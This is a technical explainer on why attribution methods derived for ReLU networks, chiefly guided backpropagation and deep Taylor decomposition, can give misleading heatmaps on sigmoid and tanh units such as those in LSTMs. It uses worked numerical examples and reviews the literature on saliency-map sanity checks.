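# Why explanation methods that assume ReLU networks can mislead when applied to networks with sigmoid and tanh units

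## What are attributions, and how do ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units differ?

Attribution methods explain a neural network's output by scoring how much each input contributed to it. The inputs may be the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap laid over them. Many of these methods send a signal backwards through the network, from the output to the inputs. Two well-known ones, guided backpropagation and deep Taylor decomposition, were derived for networks of ReLUs, units that output either zero or a positive number. Guided backpropagation drops negative signals on the way back, while deep Taylor decomposition splits the output into shares and passes them down layer by layer. Both can also be run on networks of sigmoid or tanh units, which are standard in recurrent networks such as the LSTM. They can still produce a tidy heatmap there, and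 a reader cannot tell from it that the derivation doesn't cover the network.

Guided backpropagation is a common tool. In *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2023) counted the explanation methods in more than 300 neuroimaging papers. Guided backpropagation ranked sixth, though interest in it was falling.

### Attributions and the backward pass

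A unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant (the bias) to get the pre-activation, z. It then applies an activation function f and outputs f(z). A network stacks these units in layers, and the last layer produces the network's outputs, such as one score per class.

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines an attribution for a chosen output S as a list of numbers, one per input. Each number is positive if the input raised S and negative if it lowered S.

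The most direct way to get such a number is occlusion, which sets one input to zero, runs the network again and records how far S drops. This takes a separate run for every input. The result also depends on which inputs one removes together. On images, Ancona and colleagues got visibly different maps from grey patches of different sizes.

Gradient × input multiplies each input by the derivative of S with respect to that input, which takes less computation than occlusion. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product as a first-order estimate of how S would change if the input were set to zero. It therefore estimates the occlusion score from the slope at a single point, without rerunning the network for each input.

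A backward pass computes the derivatives. The software first runs the network forward once and stores every pre-activation z. It then starts at the output with a signal of 1 and works back toward the inputs. At each step from a unit to one that feeds it, the software multiplies the signal by the unit's slope f′(z) and by the connection's weight. Where several paths meet, it adds their signals. The total at each input is the derivative of S with respect to that input, and a single backward pass computes the derivatives for all inputs.

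Ancona and colleagues point out that one can keep this procedure but replace f′(z) with another function of z, and that several attribution methods do exactly this. This makes new methods easy to write, but it also means that almost any rule will produce numbers. Whether those numbers are meaningful depends on the argument for the rule, which often relies on the shape of f.

Their small example has no activation function. A model predicts a person's capital in ten years as C = 1.05·x_1 + 10·x_2, where x_1 and x_2 are investments of $100,000 and $1,000. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. Gradient × input gives 105,000 and 10,000, which add up to the predicted $115,000, so by this measure the first investment contributed far more. Occlusion gives the same two numbers because the model is linear, but the two methods no longer agree once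 the function is nonlinear.

### Faithfulness

A heatmap can look sensible without showing what the network used, and for a real network nobody has the correct attribution to check it against. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, how accurately it reflects what the model does. They describe an imaginary system that explains a text model by highlighting random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use the system make better decisions because the sensible-looking highlights come with the correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model made its predictions.

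They suggest treating a heatmap as a claim an experiment can contradict. Deleting the highest-scoring words should change the model's decision, and deleting the lowest-scoring words should not. They also argue for assessing how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input, rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict, because every explanation simplifies and somebody will always find a counterexample. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and requires that a check be able to refute the explanation it checks.

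Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran a check of this sort on image classifiers. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, from the output layer downwards, and compared the maps before and after. Random weights destroy what the network learned, so a map that explains the trained network should change. The plain gradient map changed, but the guided backpropagation map did not change on any of the networks or datasets. It looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that involves no trained model. With gradient × input, the outline of a photographed bird stayed visible after they had randomized several blocks of layers, because multiplying by the input adds the input's own structure to the map. But the signs of the scores stopped matching the original signs almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

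*What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) disputes the 2018 finding on guided backpropagation. It repeated the randomisation check and found that the maps do depend on the weights. Both papers agree that looking at the maps is not enough. The dispute concerns the kind of network the method was designed for, since Inception v3, the photo classifier in the 2018 test, is a ReLU network.

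Ancona and colleagues trained a network with sigmoid units on handwritten digits and compared two maps for the digit zero, one from occlusion and one from integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a blank input to the actual one. The integrated-gradients map was less scattered and gave credit to the empty middle of the digit, which a person would call good evidence for a zero. They then blanked out pixels in order of score. At first, removing the pixels ranked highest by occlusion changed the output more, but from about 20 pixels on, following the integrated-gradients ranking changed it more. They suggest that the middle pixels may matter as a group but hardly at all individually, so the two methods measure different things, which the maps alone could not show.

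### Three activation functions

The table gives the formulas, the values at three pre-activations and the properties that later arguments turn on.

| | ReLU | Sigmoid | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(z) | max(0, z) | 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) | (exp(z) − exp(−z)) / (exp(z) + exp(−z)) |
| Slope f′(z) | 0 for z < 0, 1 for z > 0 | f(z)·(1 − f(z)) | 1 − f(z)² |
| Output at z = −3, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 3 | 0.047, 0.5, 0.953 | −0.995, 0, 0.995 |
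| Slope at z = −3, 0, 3 | 0, undefined, 1 | 0.045, 0.25, 0.045 | 0.010, 1, 0.010 |
| Sign of the output | zero or positive | always positive | same as the sign of z |
| Piecewise linear | yes | no | no |
| Doubling z doubles the output | yes | no | only roughly, near z = 0 |
| Saturation | none for positive z | at both ends | at both ends |

**Value at zero.** ReLU and tanh units output zero when z is zero, but a sigmoid unit outputs 0.5. A method that divides a unit's whole output among its inputs therefore has to assign them this 0.5 even when they are all zero and the unit has no bias. The sigmoid also isn't zero at any finite z, which is a problem for deep Taylor decomposition because that method looks for a point where the function is zero.

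Active ReLU units and sigmoid units have positive outputs, so the sign of the outgoing weight determines whether they raise or lower the next unit's pre-activation. A tanh unit can have a negative output, so the sign of the weight isn't enough. For example, a tanh unit with an output of −0.995 and an outgoing weight of +2 lowers the next pre-activation by 1.99. Anyone who treats positive weights or gradients as support will mistake this unit's negative contribution for a positive one.

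A ReLU is piecewise linear because its graph consists of two straight lines that meet at zero. A network of weighted sums and ReLUs is piecewise linear too. Around almost any input, the entire network is a linear function plus a constant until some unit switches on or off. Within that region, the gradient describes exactly how the output changes with the input. Sigmoid and tanh curve everywhere, so the gradient is exact only at the point where it is computed and describes the network less accurately farther away.

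**Scaling.** For any positive number a, ReLU(a·z) = a·ReLU(z), where z is the pre-activation. Doubling z from 3 to 6 therefore doubles a ReLU's output from 3 to 6, but it raises a sigmoid's output only from 0.953 to 0.998 and a tanh's from 0.995 to 0.99999. The scaling rule also means that a ReLU's slope times its pre-activation equals its output. At z = 3, this product is 1 × 3 = 3 for a ReLU, 0.136 for a sigmoid (about 14% of its output) and 0.030 for a tanh (about 3%). Because z includes the bias, doubling the inputs of a ReLU unit with a non-zero bias does not generally double its output.

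Sigmoid and tanh units saturate at large positive or negative z, meaning that their outputs flatten out and their slopes approach zero. Shrikumar and colleagues note that this makes gradients a poor guide for gates in recurrent networks, because an extreme pre-activation can matter a great deal while its gradient is close to zero. They describe a similar problem with ReLU, whose slope is zero when the unit is inactive, even though the inactivity may carry information. However, an inactive ReLU outputs zero, whereas a sigmoid at z = 3 outputs 95% of its maximum with a slope of 0.045.

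We can see how this affects an attribution in a single unit. Let z = 2·x_1 + x_2 with both inputs equal to 1, so z = 3.

| Activation | Gradient × input for x_1, x_2 | Occlusion for x_1, x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Sigmoid | 0.090, 0.045 | 0.222, 0.072 |
| Tanh | 0.020, 0.010 | 0.233, 0.031 |

With ReLU, the gradient × input estimate matches the experiment. With tanh, the estimate for x_1 is less than a tenth of the actual effect of setting x_1 to zero. Gradient × input also always gives a ratio of two to one between the inputs, because it multiplies their weights by a common slope, while occlusion gives roughly three to one for sigmoid and seven and a half to one for tanh. Rescaling a heatmap to its own maximum would hide the error in size here, but not in a larger network, where different units saturate to different degrees and the backward pass shrinks some routes far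 more than others.

### Where the units sit in an LSTM

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and feeds its own output back in at the next step. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a memory cell. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, give the standard form, which with s_t for the cell input reads:

```
i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i y_{t−1} + b_i)       input gate
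f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f y_{t−1} + b_f)       forget gate
o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o y_{t−1} + b_o)       output gate
s_t = tanh(W_s x_t + U_s y_{t−1} + b_s)    cell input
c_t = i_t ⊙ s_t + f_t ⊙ c_{t−1}            cell state
y_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)                      cell output
```

x_t is the input at step t, and y_{t−1} is the output of the previous step. Each W and U is a weight matrix, each b is a bias, σ is the sigmoid, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The three gates are sigmoid units. Tanh is applied to what enters the cell and to what leaves it. The cell state is a running sum with no activation function.

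Gates use the sigmoid because they scale a value and so need an output between 0 and 1. Tanh can be negative, so a step can lower the stored value as well as raise it. It is also bounded, which helps in a network that feeds its own output back in hundreds of times. The memory cell addresses an older problem in plain recurrent networks, where the training signal tends to fade or blow up as it travels back through the steps. In an LSTM, the signal can travel along the running sum almost unchanged, so the first word of a sentence can count as much as the last.

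For this to work, the forget gate has to stay close to one, as Arras and colleagues stress. If its pre-activation is 0 at every step, the gate is 0.5, and only about 0.1% of the stored value remains after ten steps. With a pre-activation of 3, the gate is 0.953 and about 62% remains; with 6, about 98% remains. A sigmoid gate can therefore hold a long memory only by saturating, so the gates that long memory depends on most have slopes near zero. The equations also multiply gates by signals, which raises the separate problem of how to divide credit between the two factors.

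Hydrologists still use LSTMs, although Transformers have replaced them in most language work. *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction* (2026) uses an LSTM because LSTMs simulated river flow better than Transformers in comparisons from 2022 and 2024. In *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, Cohen, Amira and colleagues (2026) describe the model that produces the river forecasts on Google's public Flood Hub site. It has two stacked LSTM layers, and the small networks that prepare the weather data for them use tanh in every layer but the last. At the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026), in *AIFL*, trained a single-layer LSTM on 18,588 river basins and designed it for the centre's real-time forecasts. It takes in 180 days of weather data through tanh layers, so there is no ReLU between the rainfall data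 and the LSTM's output for a forecaster who wants to know which days of rain led to a flood warning.

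## What does guided backpropagation assume?

Guided backpropagation was developed to show which parts of a photo activate a given unit in an image network. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a photo classifier without max-pooling, the step that shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small window. The existing visualisation tool, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus's deconvolutional network (deconvnet), traces a unit's activation back to the pixels using a record of where each window's largest value was. A network without pooling has no such record, and the deconvnet failed to give recognisable images for its higher layers. Springenberg and colleagues therefore combined the deconvnet with the ordinary gradient.

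### The rules at a ReLU

The plain gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation all handle weighted sums in the same way and differ only at the ReLUs. Let z be the unit's pre-activation in the forward pass and R the signal arriving from the layers above. Each rule sets T, the signal that continues downwards:

```
plain gradient            T = R  if z > 0,            otherwise 0
deconvnet                 T = R  if R > 0,            otherwise 0
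guided backpropagation    T = R  if z > 0 and R > 0,  otherwise 0
```

| z | R | Plain gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The backward pass then multiplies T by the unit's incoming weights, which may be negative, so a guided map can still contain negative scores. The map shows what Springenberg and colleagues call an "imputed" version of the gradient, not the derivatives themselves.

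Springenberg and colleagues dropped negative signals because these belong to units that decrease the activation they wanted to visualise, so the picture shows only what excites the chosen unit. The deconvnet needs a record of where each maximum occurred in max-pooling, so they added max-pooling to the trained network to provide one. As a control, they also used a network that had pooling from the start. They compared the images by eye and found that guided backpropagation gave cleaner ones in both networks. They did not test whether the networks depended on the highlighted pixels.

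### What the masks rely on

The mask on z is simply the slope of a ReLU: a unit with negative z is off and has nothing to pass on.

The mask on R depends on the sign of the unit's output, a. The product a·R is gradient × input applied to the unit, so it estimates the unit's contribution to the output. Because a ReLU's a is never negative, an active unit's contribution has the same sign as R, and a negative R always means the unit lowers the output. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) proves that guided backpropagation keeps a signal exactly when a·R is above zero, but the proof requires a to be zero or positive.

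The ReLU rules also don't specify whether to multiply the backward signal by the unit's slope. An active ReLU has a slope of 1, so multiplying by it changes nothing. But a tanh unit with z = 3 has a slope of about 0.01, so a deconvnet that ignores the slope passes back a signal roughly a hundred times larger than ordinary backpropagation would.

### A tanh unit that either mask silences

A small network has an input x = 1, a tanh unit h = tanh(−2x) and an output y = −3h. The pre-activation is −2, so h = −0.964 and y = 2.892. Setting x to zero makes both h and y zero, so the input alone produces the output.

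Because of the outgoing weight, the signal arriving at the tanh unit is R = −3. The true derivative multiplies this by the slope, 0.0707, and the incoming weight, −2, which gives 0.424. Saturation makes this small compared with 2.892, but the sign is right. Guided backpropagation instead sets the attribution to zero because z and R are both negative, and either mask alone would do this.

The unit's output is close to −1, the lower limit of tanh, so the unit is far from off. It adds 2.892 to y rather than lowering it, because its output and its outgoing weight are both negative. If we replace the tanh with a ReLU, the same weights give h = 0 and y = 0 whether x is 0 or 1, so an attribution of zero is correct.

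Guided backpropagation with these masks may also give different maps for networks that make identical predictions. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves every prediction unchanged. For example, y = 3·tanh(2x) computes the same function as y = −3·tanh(−2x). In the first form, z = 2 and R = 3, so both masks let the signal through and the attribution is 0.424. The same flip does not work in a ReLU network, because reversing the sign of z switches an active unit off.

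With a second input, the same error can make guided backpropagation rank the inputs in the wrong order. Let y = −3·tanh(−2x_1) + tanh(x_2), with both inputs equal to 1. The first input contributes 2.892 and the second 0.762, so x_1 accounts for 79% of the output. Guided backpropagation assigns 0 to x_1 and 0.420 to x_2. A heatmap scaled to its own maximum would show x_2 at full brightness and leave x_1 blank.

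### Sigmoid units

A sigmoid unit always has a positive output, so a negative R still marks a unit whose output lowers y. The mask on z fails, however, because a sigmoid unit with negative z still has a nonzero output and responds to its inputs. At z = −1, it outputs 0.269 and has a slope of 0.197. For example, let y = 3·σ(2x − 3) with x = 1, so that z = −1 and y = 0.807. Setting x to zero would reduce y to 0.142, and the derivative of y with respect to x is 1.180, but the mask makes the attribution zero because z is negative.

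Zero is also a poor cut-off because the sigmoid's slope is greatest there. Units with z = 0.01 and z = −0.01 behave almost identically, yet the first passes on about a quarter of its signal and the second passes on nothing.

The mask on R can also hide an input that matters. In y = −3·σ(−x), raising x from 0 to 1 lowers the sigmoid unit's output from 0.5 to 0.269, which raises y from −1.5 to −0.807 because the unit's weight is negative. The derivative at x = 1 is 0.590, but the mask makes the result zero because R is negative.

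ReLU networks share this last weakness. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) points out that both masked methods can miss inputs that contribute negatively, and gives an example where a negative signal at a hidden unit sets the scores of the inputs that feed into it to zero. For instance, if h = max(0, 2 − x) and y = 5 − h, raising x from 0 to 1 raises y from 3 to 4, but guided backpropagation scores x at zero. So even when the sign of R correctly indicates what a unit does, it can be a poor guide to what the unit's inputs do.

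### Extending the rule to other units

Springenberg and colleagues define the guided rule only for ReLUs, and later researchers disagree about how it applies even to a linear model, which has no activation function. Adebayo and colleagues considered guided backpropagation undefined for a linear model, so they left it out of their analysis of one. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, say it reduces to the plain gradient.

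Guided backpropagation can be extended to a sigmoid or tanh unit in at least three ways. One can leave the gradient unchanged, T = f′(z)·R; clip only negative signals, T = f′(z)·max(0, R); or apply both masks, which also sets T to zero wherever z is negative. The table applies these rules to the examples above, with x = 1 throughout. "Effect of x" is how much y drops when x is set to zero.

| y | z, R | Effect of x | Gradient unchanged | Clip negative signals | Both masks |
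|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3·ReLU(−2x) | −2, −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −3·tanh(−2x) | −2, −3 | 2.892 | 0.424 | 0 | 0 |
| 3·tanh(2x) | 2, 3 | 2.892 | 0.424 | 0.424 | 0.424 |
| 3·σ(2x − 3) | −1, 3 | 0.665 | 1.180 | 1.180 | 0 |
| −3·σ(−x) | −1, −3 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving the gradient unchanged at sigmoid and tanh units gives correct derivatives, though they are still close to zero at saturated units, and the result is no longer guided backpropagation. For example, *Towards Transparent AI Systems* (2016) applies guided backpropagation to models that answer questions about pictures. It notes that the part of the model that reads the question has no ReLUs, so the scores for the words are true gradients. The scores for the pixels were computed with guided backpropagation's masks, so a user who compares the two sets of scores is comparing the outputs of different methods.

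Clipping alone keeps the sigmoid unit with a positive signal, but at a tanh unit it keeps or drops a path based on the sign of R, which doesn't determine the sign of the contribution. Applying both masks adds the errors at negative z. Even with ReLUs, the rule can be applied in different places. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tested it on all the ReLUs in a network and on only those in the convolutional layers.

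The condition a·R > 0 suggests another extension, which keeps the signal whenever that product is positive and still multiplies it by the slope. Flipping a tanh unit's signs flips both a and R, so their product stays the same and both tanh networks in the table get 0.424. For a sigmoid unit, a is always positive, so this rule is the same as clipping and −3·σ(−x) still gets zero.

### Image recovery on ReLU networks

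Guided backpropagation can mislead even on ReLU networks, which meet the conditions behind the masks. Nie and colleagues gave a picture of a tabby cat to VGG-16, a ReLU photo classifier, and made maps for several classes. The plain gradient maps were noisy and changed greatly from class to class, while the guided backpropagation and deconvnet maps were much cleaner but hardly changed.

In a small network with one layer of convolutional filters, a ReLU and an output layer, all with random weights, guided backpropagation roughly reproduces the input image, whichever class is being explained. Each filter sees only a small patch of the image. For each patch, guided backpropagation adds up the weight vectors of the filters that are active on that patch and have a positive outgoing weight. An active filter's weight vector has a positive dot product with the patch. When many such vectors are added,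 their components perpendicular to the patch cancel, so the sum points in the direction of the patch. Combining these sums across patches gives roughly the original image.

Unlike guided backpropagation, the plain gradient doesn't recover the image, because it also includes the filters with negative outgoing weights. These cancel the others on average, leaving noise. The deconvnet also produces noise, because it includes inactive filters. With max-pooling, which mostly selects active units, the deconvnet starts to recover the image too.

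*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) illustrates the same effect with eight filters in two dimensions. We can construct a similar numerical example. The patch points along (1, 0), and eight filters of length 1 are spaced evenly around a circle. The four filters at ±22.5° and ±67.5° from the patch are active. The signals arriving at 67.5° and −22.5° are +1, and those at 22.5° and −67.5° are −1. The plain gradient is then (0, 1.08), at right angles to the patch. Guided backpropagation drops the two negative signals and gives (1.31, 0.54), which is 22.5° from the patch. More filters would bring the result closer to the patch's direction.

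The number of filters needed depends on the size of the patch. For filters with 3 × 3 × 3 weights, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters produced a recognisable image of a cat, while a fully connected one with 4,096 hidden units produced noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller image, the fully connected network did worse than a convolutional one with 64 filters.

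The argument also applies to the extensions to tanh and sigmoid. With both masks, the surviving weight vectors still have a positive dot product with the patch and the slope only rescales them, so a random tanh layer would also return its input. With clipping alone, the map is noise, because the slope is the same at z and −z and opposite weight vectors cancel. Applying both masks would therefore add the image-recovery problem to the sign errors these units already have.

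Trained weights are not random, so guided backpropagation recovers only part of the input image. Early filters respond to edges, for example, so patches without edges drop out of the map, leaving what looks like an outline of the object. Later layers contribute little, because the weights into different units of the first fully connected layer have very similar distributions, so the maps for those units are nearly the same.

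Nie and colleagues checked this in several ways:

- For each of 10,000 ImageNet photos, they measured the distance between the maps for two randomly chosen classes. It was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or the deconvnet, in both a random and a trained VGG-16.
- They altered a photo of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal and the guided map barely changed.
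- They loaded the trained weights for the convolutional layers and left the later layers random. The guided map looked almost the same as the one from the fully trained network.

The last result gives reason to doubt that the map can explain a classification, because the later layers use the detected features to choose a class.

### Random weights and random labels

The weight-randomisation test by Adebayo and colleagues supports the same conclusion, because the guided maps did not change. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others trained, and the guided maps barely changed. Besides Inception v3, they tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothes.

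In a separate test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a zero might be labelled seven, and trained the network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network learned nothing general about how digits relate to labels. Its guided backpropagation maps looked different from those of a normally trained network, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

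Part of the randomisation result came from a software error. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in the 2018 implementation kept the guided maps identical when the early layers were randomised. In their test on VGG-16, the maps did not change when they randomised the last layer, and stayed very similar even after they randomised some convolutional layers. The corrected, narrower finding is that guided maps depend on the early layers and largely do not depend on the late ones, which agrees with what Nie and colleagues found. It may also explain why the 2019 work on adversarially robust models found that the maps do depend on the weights.

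### Replies to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of images. If an image shows only a digit on a blank background, a map from a random network may highlight the digit, and a correct map from a trained network should too, so the similarity between the maps can't be used to judge the method. They built tasks in which the correct map differs from the obvious one. In one, each picture held two small photos, and only the photo from a certain group of classes determined the label. After they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 classifier to about 77% accuracy, guided backpropagation highlighted the photo that determined the label. It highlighted both photos on a random network and on the classifier before fine-tuning.

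This shows that guided maps can respond to training, so the strongest reading of the 2018 result is wrong. But it doesn't show that they respond to the class, because Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks, whose early filters may differ. The panda and tabby cat example involves different decisions by one network.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) report a more awkward result in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet photos with blurred copies and measured how far the network's prediction fell on average. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, though all three do better on the randomisation test. They give two reasons why the tests rank the methods differently. First, the similarity measure usually used in the randomisation test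 rewards noise, so a map of random numbers would do very well. Second, randomising the top of a network leaves the large activations further down in place, so even a faithful map should keep some of its structure. They accept that an explanation must change when the model changes, but want the randomisation test used only as a yes-or-no check, not to rank methods.

Several of these researchers helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, which also does badly on the randomisation test, but their point about noise is mathematical and holds regardless. The blurring result is a weaker defence than it looks, because a map that outlines the main object will pick out regions whose loss hurts the prediction, even if it would outline the same object for any class. The result also depends on how the pixels are removed. Sixt and colleagues cite a 2018 test by Sara Hooker and others that retrains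 the network after removing pixels. In that test, guided backpropagation did worse than a random ranking.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether large activations explain why guided maps survive randomised weights. They started the backward pass from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, then from only the smallest 10% that were not zero. The two maps were practically the same when the pass started from higher layers, so large activations can't be the main reason the maps survive. They also removed weights instead of randomising them, keeping only 0.25% of the input neurons in a linear layer, and the guided maps lost much of their content. Image recovery needs weights that point in all directions, and removing weights destroys that spread while randomising them preserves it. They conclude that a guided map shows which input information reaches the decision and should not be read as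 a score for each pixel. Their proof that the method aligns the map with the input again relies on activations that are never negative, so it doesn't cover tanh.

The randomisation test is still used in 2026, but in a more modest role. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls guided backpropagation's failure the test's most-discussed finding, and treats passing it as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test as one diagnostic among others and cites the objections of Binder and colleagues. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the routes that signals take through a network as well as the heatmaps. For some methods, the routes in a trained and a randomised network differed clearly even though the heatmaps looked alike. The paper's theory covers the plain gradient and a family of relevance rules on ReLU networks, but not guided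 backpropagation.

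## What does deep Taylor decomposition assume?

Guided backpropagation sends a modified gradient down to the inputs, and its scores need not add up to any particular total, whereas layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the network's output among the inputs. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP to break an image classifier's decision down into contributions from single pixels. LRP has several rules for dividing the output, and at first researchers chose among them mostly by trial and error. Deep Taylor decomposition is an attempt to derive the rules, and the derivation depends on ReLU at almost every step.

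### Relevance, conservation and the epsilon rule

LRP first gives the output unit a relevance equal to its output. The unit divides this relevance among the units that feed it, and each of those does the same with its share, down to the inputs. If no relevance is lost along the way, the relevances in each layer add up to the output, a property called conservation. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare it to electric current, which splits at the junctions of a circuit while the total stays the same.

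An explanation can conserve relevance and still be useless. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out that giving every pixel an equal share of the output, or giving all of it to the first pixel, would conserve relevance. Both schemes also meet their other condition, that relevances be zero or positive, so whether an explanation is correct depends on the rule for dividing a unit's relevance.

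The epsilon rule divides it in proportion to what each input contributed to the pre-activation z:

```
R_i = Σ_j  x_i·w_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j)) · R_j
```

Here x_i is the output of a lower unit i, w_ij is its weight into the upper unit j, and R_j is the relevance of unit j. The small positive number ε keeps the denominator away from zero, with the sign of zero taken as +1. Without ε, inputs that nearly cancel get very large scores. If two inputs contribute 5 and −4.9, then z = 0.1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 50 and −49. With ε = 0.1, the shares are 25 and −24.5. These are still large, and they add up to only 0.5, so half of the relevance is lost. A bias also takes a share, because z includes it. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, still call division by small values the main drawback of current LRP methods. Their version avoids most such divisions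 but conserves relevance only up to a constant factor.

In a ReLU network, the epsilon rule with ε = 0 gives the same scores as gradient × input, as Sixt and colleagues note. Suppose a unit's relevance is its output a_j times g_j, the derivative of the network's output with respect to a_j. The rule passes x_i·w_ij·(a_j/z_j)·g_j to unit i. For an active ReLU, a_j/z_j and the unit's slope are both 1, so the backward pass multiplies by the same numbers as the ordinary gradient. Software can apply the rule to any network because the activation function doesn't appear in it, but a_j/z_j equals the slope only for units like ReLU.

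Another group of LRP rules, the αβ-rules, weights positive and negative contributions separately, by α and β respectively, with α − β = 1. Deep Taylor decomposition leads to the rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which ignores negative contributions. The choice of rule remains open in current work. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes LRP as a family of rules and says users should justify the one they pick for each layer.

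### Expanding a function around a root point

A first-order Taylor expansion estimates a function f from its value and its slopes at a reference point x̃:

```
f(x) = f(x̃) + Σ_i (slope of f in direction i at x̃)·(x_i − x̃_i) + remainder
```

Montavon and colleagues choose a reference point where f is zero, which they call a root point. The first term is then zero, so the sum divides the whole output, apart from the remainder, among the inputs. They take each term of the sum as the relevance of one input. Their example is a network that detects buildings. For a photo of a building, a good root point would be the same photo with the building blurred. The two photos differ only in the building's pixels, so only those pixels would get relevance.

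Searching for a root of a whole network, meaning an image for which its output is zero, is slow and may fail, and the remainder of the Taylor expansion can be large. When Montavon and colleagues tried this on a small network that detected handwritten digits, a large part of the output was missing from the heatmap. They therefore expand one unit at a time, because the root of a single unit has a simple formula.

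### The derivation for one layer of ReLUs

They start with a layer of ReLUs whose outputs are added up:

```
h_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i·w_ij + b_j)     with every b_j ≤ 0
y   = Σ_j h_j
```

The relevance to divide is y. Since y is the sum of the hidden outputs h_j, its slope with respect to each h_j is 1 and the Taylor expansion has no remainder. ReLU outputs cannot be negative, so the only possible root is the point where every h_j is zero. Expanding around that root gives each hidden unit a relevance equal to its own output, R_j = h_j.

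The next expansion divides R_j among the inputs. An inactive unit has no relevance to pass on. An active unit has many roots, because its output reaches zero anywhere on the plane where z_j = 0. Starting from the actual input x, we can move in some direction v until we reach this plane. The unit stays active all the way there, so its output is a linear function of the inputs and again there is no remainder. Putting the root into the expansion gives

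```
R_i = v_i·w_ij / (Σ_k v_k·w_kj) · R_j
```

Each choice of direction gives a different rule. If the inputs can be any real numbers, Montavon and colleagues take the shortest path to the plane, which runs along the weight vector, so each input's share is proportional to its squared weight. But if the inputs come from another layer of ReLUs, the shortest path may lead to negative values, which that layer cannot produce.

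For non-negative inputs, they choose a different path. They shrink all the inputs with positive weights towards zero at the same rate and leave the others alone. Once the shrinking inputs have reached zero, the pre-activation contains only non-negative inputs times negative weights, plus a bias that is zero or negative. It cannot be above zero, so the unit must have switched off somewhere along the path, and that is the root. The result is the z-plus rule, where w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise:

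```
R_i = Σ_j  x_i·w_ij⁺ / (Σ_k x_k·w_kj⁺) · R_j
```

This is the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0. The relevances are never negative and add up to the relevance from the layer above.

### One unit worked through

A unit with inputs (1, 2, 1), weights (2, 1, −1) and no bias has contributions of 2, 2 and −1, so its pre-activation z is 3 and its output is also 3. To find the root, we multiply the two inputs with positive weights by a factor s and keep the third at 1. The pre-activation is then 4s − 1, which is zero at s = 0.25, so the root is (0.25, 0.5, 1). Each input's relevance is its weight times the distance it moved, which gives 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 for the first input, 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 for the second and 0 for the third.

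The z-plus formula gives the same result directly: the positive contributions are 2 and 2, so each of these inputs gets half of 3.

Setting the third input to zero raises the output from 3 to 4, so this input lowered the output by 1. The heatmap omits this negative evidence, and a reader would think that the input played no part. The other two scores have shrunk from 2 to 1.5 each, so they still add up to the output of 3.

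Other roots of the same unit give very different answers:

| Path to the root | Root | Relevances |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink the inputs with positive weights (z-plus rule) | (0.25, 0.5, 1) | 1.5, 1.5, 0 |
| Shortest path (squared weights) | (0, 1.5, 1.5) | 2, 0.5, 0.5 |
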